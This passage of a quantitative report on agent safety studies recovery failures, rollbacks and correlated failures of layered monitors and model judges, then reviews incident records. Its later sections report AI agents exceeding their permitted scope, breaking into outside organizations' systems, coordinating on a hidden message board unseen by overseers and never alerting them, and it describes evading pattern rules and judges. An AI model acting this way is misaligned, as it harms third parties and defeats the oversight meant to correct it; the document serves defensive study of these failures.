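Agents also make such mistakes without any rollback. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) searched recorded runs in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps for shopping, payments and similar tasks, for cases where a block of code failed after some of its changes had taken effect and the agent then tried again. In an estimated 24.6% of these recoveries (95% interval 15.6% to 34.4%), the agent did further harm. Two-thirds of the harmful recoveries duplicated something, such as an order, and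 the others deleted user data or made a new mistake, such as buying the wrong product. Most of the runs came from older or small models, and nearly all the confirmed cases involved the shopping app.

The agents hardly ever repaired this harm. The violation remained at the end of the run in 49 of 51 cases, including those where the database didn't confirm the original partial change. Counting only the agents' own repairs, δ was close to zero.

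*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) compares runs containing a deliberate fault with matching runs without one. In the main test, a server carried out the agent's request but the confirmation was lost. Two small open models completed 84% of the tasks without the fault. With it, they recovered in 47% of the cases they could otherwise complete. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 recovered in about 21% of cases when the software simply retried after an error. Both models ran under the same retry rule, so this figure probably reflects the rule more than the models' judgement.

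Recovery also depends on when the fault strikes. The next table shows how often the two commercial models recovered on four tasks.

| Time of the fault | Simple retry | Check first, then retry |
|---|---|---|
| Before anything changed | 77% | 77% |
| Partway through the change | 0% | 26% |
| After the change, before the confirmation | 43% | 75% |

Checking first helps when the agent only needs to know whether the change went through. If the change is half-finished, the agent also needs a way to finish or remove it, and only one of the four tasks had a way that worked.

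The best protection against lost confirmations was to have every server recognise and ignore repeated requests, which raised recovery across all twelve test tasks to 97%. This works best when the retry is an exact copy, but Trofimov and Novikov's agents rewrote their code after a failure. The same kind of matching would have caught all the harmful changes in only 14 to 18 of 30 harmful recoveries. In 30 runs, it would also have matched changes that the task required. For instance, an agent may have to put a product back in the cart after clearing it.

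Agents that operate a computer through its screen seldom try to return to an earlier state. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) pushed such agents off course partway through a task. They then replayed the rest of a successful run to test whether the agent had restored the earlier state, including anything not visible on the screen. Agents rarely restored it unprompted, but a separate recovery step with a description of the target state raised the success rate more than tenfold. Poor recovery sometimes left the run in a worse state than carrying on would have.

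Undoing a change cleanly also seems harder than avoiding a destructive one. bayesiansapien's *GPT-5.5* (2026), a set of notes on OpenAI's published test results, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.90 for avoiding destructive actions but only 0.52, up from 0.18, for reverting its own changes without destroying the user's work. In a later OpenAI test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 for not overwriting a user's changes, and 0.44 for both preserving them and completing the task correctly. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, which reduces the number of hazards but doesn't show that it is any better at undoing such actions.

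These studies count successful recoveries but don't record how long they took, so they can't supply a value for δ. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works, found 27 that dealt with recovery, none of which reported how often it succeeded, how much was lost or what it cost. For now, the nearest substitute for δ is the interval between event and detection in real incidents.

### Rollbacks that erase later work

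Restoring the exact state from before an agent's mistake may be the wrong fix, because it can erase later work. In small tests in *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), restoring a saved file always erased edits that someone had made after the mistake. A merge kept the later edits if they were in a different paragraph, and left the decision to a person if they were on the same line. In a database, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row added to it later, although the database then looked exactly as it had before the agent's action.

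The same race formula gives the chance that a full rollback erases someone else's work. If other people change a file once an hour on average, that chance is 8% when the rollback comes after five minutes on average, and 50% when it comes after an hour on average. Restoring the shop's whole database from backup at nine in the morning would bring back the customer records but delete every order placed overnight.

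Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for an exact undo. Someone must have saved the complete earlier state, the agent must be able to restore it without another person's help, and nobody outside may have seen the changed state or acted on it. If an agent has emailed customer records to a stranger and lacks permission to restore the database, a complete backup of the records meets only the first condition.

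### Why 0.8% of actions is not 0.8% of hazards

The 0.8% of tool calls that appeared irreversible to Anthropic, such as emails to customers, amount to about 8,000 calls in its sample. *q* is a share of the hazards that get past the safeguards, and most tool calls are not hazards, so 0.008 is not a suitable value for *q*.

If a share *r* of actions is irreversible, and an irreversible action is *c* times as likely as any other to be a hazard, then the irreversible share of hazards is

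cr / (cr + 1 − r)

With r = 0.008, this share is 0.8% if *c* = 1, 7.5% if *c* = 10, and 29% if *c* = 50. The value of *c* is probably well above 1, because many other calls only read something. Safeguards lower the share if they examine irreversible actions more strictly, because fewer of those hazards get through.

The 0.8% also depends on which agents are in the sample. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, and agents that make many calls, for example to edit files, count for more than agents that finish in a few. An agent that answers customers' emails all day would have a much higher share of actions that cannot be undone.

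The irreversible share is much larger when counting tools instead of calls. Waghmare and Sufi classed 21.5% of 536 tools as irreversible, which is 57% of the tools that change anything. The two shares are compatible because agents may rarely use the irreversible tools. The labels are still drafts. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with the help of an AI, half stayed the same and nearly all the others moved to a stricter class.

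A sequence of calls may also be harmful even when each call looks harmless. Reading a private file and opening a web page change nothing, but an agent that does both can leak the file's contents by putting them in the page's address. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded attacks on agents and compared two rules for when to ask a person. Asking before every change covered 18 of 29 attacks. Also asking before certain web requests once the agent had read data covered all 29. Anthropic could not identify such combinations in its data because it analysed calls without following whole runs.

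*q* depends on how quickly harm arrives, so even the correct share of irreversible hazards would not give its value. An email with the wrong delivery date cannot be unsent, but a correction may reach the customer before the mistake matters. Shutting down a web shop is easy to reverse, but the shop loses sales from the first minute.

### Giving repair more time

Because faster repair can't lower the risk below *q*, operators also need to delay the harm. An email program can hold each message for ten minutes before sending it. If someone detects and cancels bad messages at a constant rate, taking five minutes on average, 14% of them (e^(−2)) go out, rather than all. A database can mark rows as deleted and remove them a week later. Trofimov and Novikov discuss holding back all the changes in a block of code until the whole block has succeeded, though they have not tested this. Holding changes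 back this way would prevent half-finished changes, but not a completed order for the wrong product.

Staged release slows harm by exposing fewer people to it. Popov and colleagues note that companies usually deploy a new type of self-driving car on a small scale first and add more if nothing goes wrong. An agent could similarly apply a change to 1% of customers first. If this cuts α from 1 to 0.01 per hour and repair still takes an hour on average, the chance of an accident falls from 50% to 1%.

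However, if the operator relies on customers' complaints to notice the problem, detection may slow down as much as the harm does. With both α and δ at 0.01, the chance of an accident is 50% again, although it would affect fewer people. A staged release therefore works much better with an automatic check, such as comparing row counts after every deletion.

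## Safeguards that fail together

In the basic model, adding a second safeguard that misses one hazard in ten cuts the accident rate to a tenth. This holds only if the hazards that get past the first safeguard are no harder for the second to catch than other hazards. Suppose two AI models review the database agent's commands, and neither has access to the configuration file. If one approves the delete command because it can't identify the address as the live shop's, the other probably will too.

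### The beta factor

Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning that one cause defeats several safeguards at once. Their standard model adds a single parameter, the beta factor β. It is the fraction of a safeguard's misses that have a cause which also defeats all the other safeguards. Each safeguard then misses a hazard through a common cause with probability βm, and for reasons of its own with probability (1 − β)m. The chance that all *n* safeguards miss is approximately

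βm + ((1 − β)m)^n

Each added layer shrinks the second term and leaves the first unchanged, so the joint miss probability cannot fall below βm. The next table applies this to the illustrative agent, which meets an average of eight hazards in 40 hours and has layers that each miss one hazard in ten.

| Layers | 40-hour risk, β = 0 | β = 1% | β = 10% | β = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% |
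| 2 | 7.7% | 8.3% | 13% | 34% |
| 3 | 0.80% | 1.6% | 8.2% | 33% |
| 4 | 0.08% | 0.87% | 7.7% | 33% |
| No limit | 0% | 0.80% | 7.7% | 33% |

With β at 10%, about 8% of runs still end in an accident however many layers the operator adds. An unlimited number of layers then protects exactly as well as two independent ones. Each extra layer also no longer allows a run ten times as long. An operator who tolerates a 1% risk would have to stop this agent after about five hours, even with a hundred layers.

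Once there are three layers, removing common causes of failure reduces risk more than adding another safeguard. A fourth layer lowers the risk from 8.2% to 7.7%, while halving β with three layers lowers it to 4.6%. Agent safeguards have many common causes of failure to remove. An outage can disable every reviewer that runs on the same service, and if a summary omits the user's rule, both the agent and the model checking its work can miss that rule. The reminder and the action check that Shen and colleagues combined also shared a weak point, because both relied on the stored rules.

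### Commands that are hard for every reviewer

Safeguards can fail together even if they have no component in common. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why, for programs that separate teams write to the same specification. The argument carries over to reviewers of commands. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen reviewer misses the dangerous command x. For a given command, two separately chosen reviewers both miss with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all dangerous commands, this is

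E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the probability that both reviewers would fail if their failures were independent, and the variance of θ is the amount added to it. The two reviewers fail independently only if all commands are equally hard.

Suppose that one dangerous command in ten is obscure, and that each reviewer misses 55% of obscure commands and 5% of plain ones. One reviewer misses 10% of dangerous commands overall, but two reviewers both miss 3.3%, rather than the 1% expected if their misses were independent. Obscure commands make up 93% of the commands that both miss, so a third reviewer with the same miss rates would miss about half of those that remain. Hard tasks distort an agent's apparent failure rate over time in the same way.

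In this model, the chance that all reviewers miss a command falls toward zero as reviewers are added, though slowly, as long as every reviewer has some chance of catching every command. The beta-factor model corresponds to an extreme case in which a few commands get past every reviewer. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that one correlation number could describe the whole pattern, since the chance of failing together varies with the input. A β estimated with two layers is therefore an unreliable basis for predicting how often five would fail together.

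Four years later, Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the versions come from different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. For methods A and B, the chance that both fail is

E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive when both methods tend to miss the same inputs and negative when each tends to catch what the other misses. Suppose half of all dangerous commands are disguised and half look ordinary. Safeguard A misses 18% of the disguised commands and 2% of the ordinary ones, and safeguard B does the reverse. Each misses 10% overall, but both miss the same command only 0.36% of the time, compared with 1% if their failures were independent. Two safeguards like A would both miss 1.6%.

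### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers once hoped to get very reliable software by having separate teams write versions of the same program and combining the outputs by vote. Knight and Leveson reported the best-known test of this idea in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and was then run on a million more.

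Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right in 99% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and in two of those tests eight programs failed.

Many of the shared mistakes came from mathematics that is easy to get wrong. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives different answers once the computer rounds the numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a line, accounted for an angle of 0 degrees but forgot 180 degrees. Roughly half of all the faults appeared in more than one program, and the shared faults occurred at both universities.

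Knight and Leveson suggest that testing may remove unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. If so, AI reviewers have the same problem whenever developers tune them on similar test sets. A follow-up analysis by Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to prevent shared faults.

Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misstating it. The original claim concerned one small program, and it was that redundant software may be less reliable than the independence formula predicts, not that it is useless.

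### AI-written programs make shared mistakes too

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to coding agents, using five agent harnesses, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the entry tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently.

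Nearly all of this overlap seems to come from one mistake. The specification requires the smallest circle that contains three points, but many agents computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. The published counts imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 tests. The mistake appeared in programs in all three languages, so changing the language did not prevent it.

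Majority voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, which Ron and colleagues consider strong evidence for the method. But over four-fifths of the improvement came from outvoting one very poor program that failed 10,469 tests. Voting also doesn't correct the circle mistake when two of the three programs share it.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) examined what makes AI-written programs fail differently, using 224 programming problems and twelve models, many of them old or small. Voting among three or five programs achieved 43% to 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have brought, but only about a quarter when all the programs came from one model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, even with an instruction to write an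 unconventional solution. Reviewing commands is a different task from writing programs, but running the same reviewing model a second time with different instructions would probably add little.

Combining people and AI can work much better. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of programs that fail only if both programs fail, like two safeguards that can each block an action. The human-written programs were old enough to contain no AI-written code. The next table shows how much pairing reduced the failure rate on two of the three problems.

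| Pair | First problem, single programs fail once in 10,000 tests | Second problem, once in 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Two human programs | 168-fold | 212-fold |
| Two AI programs | 3,345-fold | 119-fold |
| One of each | 6,342-fold | 407-fold |
| Independence would give | 10,000-fold | 100,000-fold |

The mixed pairs did best on both problems, but their failures were close to independent only on the first. In some other groups of programs for the first problem, mixed pairs failed together less often than independent programs would, which Littlewood and Miller had shown to be possible. One reason is that commercial models rarely failed the tests that human programmers found hardest. Estimates at such low failure rates are unreliable because a single remaining fault can account for most of the failures.

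Designers of physical systems often go further and use different principles of operation. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives the example of aircraft instruments that estimate speed or altitude by different physical means. It also describes a drawback of keeping safeguards separate. Boeing decided against separately developed software versions for its 777 because they would have restricted contact between software and system engineers, and that contact helps to catch errors in the requirements. Anthropic's auto mode makes a similar trade-off by withholding the agent's explanations from its classifier.

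### One rule layer and four model judges

Programs that fail on the same test are only an analogy for safeguards that miss the same command. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured safeguards directly, using 1,119 labelled agent actions from three collections. According to the labels, a safeguard should block 560 of the actions, allow 379 and warn about 180.

Yang tested one rule layer, which consists of 174 text patterns and uses no AI model, and four judges. The judges were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and three Claude models, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. The judges received the type of action, the tool and the content, but not the human-written description, which often gives the danger away. Every layer could return "allow", "warn", "block" or "review", which refers the action to a person.

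If a referral counts as a catch, Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of the 560 dangerous actions, or 10.5%. If their misses were independent, both models would have missed about 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 29, or 5.2%. When one missed an action, the other also missed it about half the time.

The rule layer missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions, more than either of these judges, but only seven actions (1.3%) got past both the rule layer and Opus. That is close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. The illustrative agent would have a 34% risk of an accident in 40 hours with the two judges as its only safeguards, compared with 9.5% with the rule layer and Opus.

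Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers. If P is the share of dangerous actions that all layers miss, and g is the geometric mean of their individual miss probabilities, the number is

n_eq = ln P / ln g

This is how many independent layers, each with miss probability g, would together miss a share P. For the two pairs, the calculation gives

Haiku and Opus: ln 0.0518 / ln 0.105 = 1.32

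Rule layer and Opus: ln 0.0125 / ln 0.119 = 2.06

The 95% interval is 1.16 to 1.49 for the judges and 1.72 to 2.48 for the rule layer and Opus. The second interval includes 2, so the excess over 2 may well be chance.

The measure can be misleading when one layer is much weaker than the other. A judge that misses 1% of dangerous actions and a blocklist that misses 50% would count as at least 1.74 layers, even if the blocklist caught nothing that the judge missed. Yang therefore reports the lowest possible value next to each result. This minimum is 1.00 for Haiku and Opus, and 1.06 for the rule layer and Opus.

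The other pairs follow the same pattern. If referrals count as misses, any two judges are worth 1.22 to 1.44 independent layers, while the rule layer and any one judge are worth 1.86 to 2.09. All four judges together are worth only 1.65. Choosing judges from different companies did not clearly help, since a DeepSeek model overlapped with the other judges about as much as the Claude models did with each other.

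Yang estimated that shared difficulty accounts for 32% to 62% of the judges' overlap, depending on the methods used to score difficulty and count referrals. The rest of the overlap is not evidence of a shared mechanism, because an imperfect difficulty score misses some of the difficulty.

### Referrals, unfamiliar commands and attackers

Five of Yang's conclusions change depending on whether referring a dangerous action to a person counts as catching it. GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the dangerous actions, far more than any other layer. Its miss rate was 1.4% if referrals count as catches and 9.8% if they count as misses. The four judges together missed five actions under the first rule and 19 under the second.

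Whether to count a referral as a miss depends on the person who receives it, and Yang had no data on these reviewers. Testers caught few of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's August experiment, so it is safer to count referrals as misses unless operators have measured how well their own reviewers do.

The rule layer works poorly in some settings, despite its low overlap with the judges. It missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a collection on cloud systems and databases, which its patterns don't target. Yang also tested the safeguards on risky shell commands collected by another team. The rule layer missed 431 of 558, the judges missed most of them too, and each pairing of the rule layer with a judge was only about midway between complete overlap and independence.

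People and models wrote the test actions for evaluation, so their mix may differ from what agents do in real work. Nobody adapted the actions to get past the safeguards. An attacker who knows the patterns can word a command to match none of them, then concentrate on fooling the judge. A score near 2 therefore gives no assurance that the two layers would stop someone searching for commands that both miss.

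Even for ordinary errors, Yang's data do not prove that the rule layer and the judges fail independently. Their misses overlap no more than chance would predict, but three of the four pairs have too few joint misses to rule out a moderate excess.

### When the agent and its reviewer share blind spots

Even with a single safeguard, the basic model multiplies the hazard rate λ by the miss probability *m*, which assumes that the reviewer catches the agent's own mistakes as reliably as any others. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies the covariance formula to this problem for AI models that write software and AI models that check it. A model that tends to produce a certain flaw may also tend to classify it as normal, and so may a checker with similar training.

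Ghanem proposes measuring this with a ratio:

ρ = miss rate on the builder's own flaws / miss rate on flaws from elsewhere

If a reviewer misses 10% of planted commands but 30% of the dangerous commands the agent generates itself, ρ is 3, and using planted commands would underestimate the miss rate for the agent's own commands by a factor of three. Anthropic tested auto mode on both planted commands and agents' real actions, but the classifier and the kinds of danger also differed between the tests, so the results can't be used to estimate ρ.

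A reviewer from another company removes only some of the overlap. Ghanem lists six things a builder and a checker may share: training data, model ancestry, training procedure, surrounding software, checking method, and the standard they check against. Companies train on much of the same public text, which would fit Yang's finding that judges from different companies overlap. If the user's instruction is wrong or ambiguous, every reviewer that compares actions with it may approve the same harmful command. Ghanem's broader claim, that AI models fail together when they build, defend and test the same software, is still a hypothesis.

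### Safety methods used in training

Developers also combine methods meant to make a model safe before deployment. In the risk model, these methods would lower the hazard rate rather than the miss probability. Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that if ten methods each have a 10% chance of failure and fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If the ten always fail together, that chance is 10%.

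They compared seven methods against seven conditions in which a method may fail. Five of the methods are compatible, or might be, with the way companies now train models:

- In **human feedback**, people rate a model's answers and training reinforces the ones they prefer.
- In **AI feedback**, a model does the rating according to written principles.
- In **weak-to-strong training**, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model.
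- In **debate**, two models argue opposing sides before a human judge.
- In **representation engineering**, developers find and change a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty.

| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback, weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost | No | No | Unclear | No |
| Abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Fails | Fails | Fails | No |
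| The model learns early to fake good behaviour | Fails | Fails | No | Fails |
| AI systems collude | No | Fails | Fails | No |
| Narrow training causes broad misbehaviour | Fails | Fails | Fails | No |
| Judging work is no easier than doing it | Fails | Fails | Fails | No |
| Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

"Fails" here means only that the method might fail. AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are vulnerable under the same six conditions, and human feedback is vulnerable under five of them. Combining the three methods therefore gives a developer little protection against the conditions they share.

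Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, and Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them. Both are still vulnerable if good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations. It is also unclear whether debate works in practice or fits into current training. The two remaining methods, Scientist AI and iterated amplification, would depart further from current practice. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals. In iterated amplification, people break hard tasks into parts that weaker AI systems can do. Dung and Mai expect both methods to avoid many of the shared weaknesses, but with drawbacks that companies may refuse to accept.

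The table is a set of judgements, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. The yes-or-no entries don't give probabilities, and two methods vulnerable to the same condition may still fail in different models. The table is a reasonable guide to which combinations deserve testing, but it can't be used to calculate β.

A failure in training also differs from a reviewer's miss because it affects every run. If a model has learned to behave well only under observation, every copy has the same problem, and a reviewer that went through the same training may have it too. Such a failure can raise λ and *m* together. Running more agents doesn't average it out, and adding another safeguard built on the same model may not help much.

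### Choosing the next layer

If the existing safeguards together miss a share P of hazards, and a new layer would miss a fraction *c* of those, the accident rate falls from λP to

λPc

A new layer's own miss probability is a good estimate of *c* only if the layer fails independently of the existing ones. Yang's counts show how much the two numbers can differ. The next table starts with Opus and adds one layer at a time, counting referrals as misses.

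| Layer added | Its own miss rate | Share of remaining misses it also misses (*c*) | Actions still missed, of 560 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | 10.9% | – | 61 |
| Haiku | 13.6% | 57% | 35 |
| Sonnet | 19.1% | 91% | 32 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.8% | 59% | 19 |
| Rule layer | 13.9% | 11% | 2 |

GPT-5.5 is the most accurate single layer, but it misses 59% of the actions that the other three judges miss. The rule layer is less accurate, but it misses only two of the 19 actions that all four judges miss. That is 11%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 31%, which is still far below the value for any judge. Putting the rule layer directly behind Opus would have left seven missed actions, compared with 19 for the four judges together.

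This result doesn't depend on the order of the table. Yang took each group of three judges and compared adding the rule layer with adding the fourth judge. Across all four groups, the rule layer caught 86 of the actions the groups had missed and the fourth judge caught 22, although the two had almost the same average accuracy. If referrals count as catches, the rule layer caught 31 and the fourth judge caught 21.

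Making one safeguard more accurate may not help it catch anything the others miss. An extra set of rules for cloud systems lowered the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% but caught no action that any group of three judges had missed. A crude blocklist of 50 patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions, yet it caught nine that the groups had let through. On these numbers, an operator should add neither, because the cloud rules would be useful only if the judges were unavailable, and the full rule layer catches far more than the blocklist.

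To choose a layer, an operator can therefore collect dangerous actions that the current safeguards missed and test each candidate on them. These actions should come from the agent's own work where possible, because planted commands may not reveal blind spots that the agent and its reviewers share. Candidates that use different information or a different method from the current safeguards are natural to try first. Yang did not test permission systems or sandboxes, which limit what a command can do without judging its text, so an operator would need to measure separately how often they miss the same actions as model judges.

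## What incident reports and recorded agent runs can measure

Each rate in these models is the number of events divided by the number of opportunities for them. An accident report provides one event but seldom shows how many similar runs went well, how many dangerous attempts failed, or how many agents gave up before anything happened. Recorded runs can provide both counts, but only if the logs include uneventful steps.

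### A registry without a count of runs

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, collected 487 public records of agent failures and vulnerabilities disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. They searched 17 kinds of source, from court documents to security advisories, and merged duplicate reports so that each event counts once.

The registry separates realized harm from demonstrations that harm is possible. In July 2025, a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a live production database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions not to change anything. The registry counts this as realized harm. A month earlier, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. No source documents harm to a customer, so the registry counts this only as a demonstration.

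In 336 records, a generative AI system itself took the action, and 81 of these (24%) involve realized harm. The next table divides the 336 records by how independently the agent acted. Its last column, calculated from the published counts, gives the share of records that began with a real attack or an agent's own failure. The rest began with researchers disclosing a flaw or demonstrating an attack.

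| Type of agent | Records | Realized harm | Began with a real attack or failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 8% | 8% |
| Copilot that asks for approval | 25 | 8% | 8% |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 24% | 31% |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 54% | 56% |

The share of records that involve harm is more than six times as high for fully autonomous agents as for assistants, but this doesn't show how full autonomy affects the likelihood of harm, because nobody knows how many runs the records came from. There are 7 harmful records for assistants and 32 for fully autonomous agents. If fully autonomous agents had made about 4.6 times as many runs as assistants, both groups would have the same rate of recorded harm per run. If assistants had made a thousand times as many runs as fully autonomous agents, the rate for autonomous agents would be more than 4,000 times as high.

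The groups also differ in how their cases came to light, with researchers supplying 92% of the records on assistants but only 44% of those on fully autonomous agents. This affects the share of records that involve harm, because researchers usually publish a flaw before anyone has exploited it. Only 3 of their 242 records involve harm, compared with 78 of the 94 that began with a real attack or failure. When Kumar and colleagues gave every group in the full registry the same mix of sources, the harm shares became 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, and most of the pattern disappeared.

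The adjusted figures don't prove that autonomy is harmless either. If autonomous agents cause more accidents, they also generate more records of real failures, so holding the mix of sources constant removes part of the effect. The adjusted share for approval-gated copilots relies on just three records of real attacks or failures.

Even the overall share of records with realized harm, 24%, depends on who publishes. One security researcher's website supplied 75 of the 336 records, none with realized harm, and excluding those records raises the share to 31%.

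The registry is also a poor source of miss probabilities. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't establish whether a safeguard held or failed, and companies rarely publish reports of commands they blocked.

The incident records are more useful as a list of starting events, which the fuel companies' analysts had trouble compiling systematically. Ninety-two records involve no attacker, and 87 of those involve actual harm. By contrast, all 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a benchmark for agent security, depend on an attacker's hidden instructions. An operator who tested only with InjecAgent would not test for a mistake like the database agent's.

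### Twenty-two incidents and the runs nobody reported

Bouke's audit in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* examines fewer cases in more detail. It covers 22 incidents disclosed between January 2025 and September 2026, each with a first-hand report from a developer, an evaluator or a public body.

| Finding | Incidents |
|---|---|
| An action took effect outside the permitted scope | 20 |
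| The environment had an unintended route to the internet | 19 |
| The agent continued instead of stopping or asking for help | 13 |
| The task was impossible within the permitted scope | 6 |
| The report doesn't reveal whether the task was possible | 9 |

The 20 out of 22 does not imply a boundary yield of 91%, and the 13 out of 22 does not estimate the chance that an agent continues, because incident reports tend to leave out agents that stopped safely or were blocked. Suppose 1,000 agents face an impossible task, and 950 stop safely, 40 make a forbidden attempt that the boundary blocks, and 10 make one that succeeds. Only the last 10 are likely to become incident reports. Someone who read only those reports would think that agents never stop and boundaries never hold, although 95% of the agents stopped and the boundary blocked 80% of the attempts.

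Impossible tasks are probably a cause of incidents, because the developers name them in their explanations. It is less certain how common they are. When a second reader classified the same reports, the two readers agreed on whether the task was feasible in only 55% of cases. They disagreed mostly because one inferred an answer where the other marked it as unknown.

The sample also provides little evidence about ordinary use, because only one of the 22 incidents, the deletion of a production database, happened in deployment. The others come from evaluations, internal tests and training, where developers often switch off safeguards but keep detailed transcripts.

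### The ratio of 47 in the Hugging Face case

One incident does permit a comparison with a denominator. In the test behind the Hugging Face attack, the 198 never-solved tasks (of 898) made up 93% of those discussed on the agents' message board. If agents discussed D different tasks, the shares they discussed in each group were

never-solved tasks: 0.93 D / 198

solved tasks: 0.07 D / 700

Dividing the first by the second cancels D:

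(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

A never-solved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up on the board. The 93% is rounded, so the exact ratio could be from 44 to 51.

The ratio compares violation rates per task, not per attempt. Agents on unsolved tasks couldn't finish early, which gave them more time to find the board. Under constant rates, the chance of a violation equals the rate per attempt times the average number of attempts. A run ten times as long therefore has ten times the risk, even if the agent is no more likely to break a rule on any one attempt. Separating longer exposure from a higher rate would require the number of attempts per task, which OpenAI did not publish.

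OpenAI published a chart of message-board use by reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much an agent may think. By Bouke's reading, participation was near zero at the three lowest settings and rose to about 7% at the highest. That fits the exposure explanation, but more reasoning also makes an agent more capable, so *a* and *b* may have risen as well.

### An alarm that didn't stop the run

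OpenAI had warnings long before the attack. Its technical report describes agents leaving one another notes on an internal software package server in May 2026. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the network. Responders traced the activity to the cybersecurity test and found the agents' improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

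The agents' heavy use crashed the server on 4 July. OpenAI then took the server offline, closed the routes it knew about and resumed its tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way to exchange messages, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems.

The June alarm ended no runs, so in the competing-hazards model it belongs to a monitor that only observes. Counting the alarm as a catch would give a miss probability of zero for a safeguard that prevented nothing. The useful number is the chance that the whole process fails, including the alarm, the person who reads it, and the decision to stop the run.

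Axios reports that only a handful of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board considered alerting OpenAI, and that none did. Redwood Research, which investigated the incident with METR, counted more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. The investigators' account includes the reasoning of agents that joined the attack despite recognizing that it was outside their task.

### An agent that tried to give up

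Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during tests. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. A fourth case, which came to light in August, involved the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 whose abort command didn't work. After failing to abort, it broke into other organizations' systems.

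Someone reading a report that recorded only the outcome would conclude that this agent kept going until it did harm. Bouke therefore proposes recording attempts to stop separately from successful stops. An operator who saw that the agent had tried to stop but couldn't would repair the abort command before retraining the model.

The four incidents consisted of seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found six of the seven runs. After discovering the seventh, it searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no further cases of similar severity. The first search gives a rate of one such run per 23,500 transcripts, and the second gives one per 69 million. The rates differ almost entirely because the second search covered far more transcripts, most of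 which probably offered no comparable opportunity.

In another of the four incidents, an internal research model broke into real systems, realized that they were real and ended its attack. When Anthropic restarted the model from earlier points in the transcript, it usually continued attacking, so the original run was weak evidence that the model stops safely. Restarting a run many times gives a far better estimate of how often the agent would stop, because a single run is only one draw from a distribution.

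In the UK AI Security Institute's incident, also with Claude Mythos 5, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, and it then took unauthorized actions there, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The institute's report, which Bouke quotes, states that a faulty prompt in some runs made the agent believe the task had no solution. An agent that wrongly believes a task is impossible may act as it would if the task really were impossible, so a log should record both the prompt the agent received and whether a solution existed.

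### How long incidents went unnoticed

In the model of a race between harm and repair, the repair rate δ depends partly on how long it takes to notice that something has gone wrong. The three incidents with the clearest dates each took more than a week to notice.

| Incident in 2026 | Event | Detection by the developer | Gap | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July | about a week | 21 July |
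| OpenAI agent and an Australian government portal | 18 June | 11 August | 54 days | 24 September |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and the failed abort | January | August | about 7 months | September |

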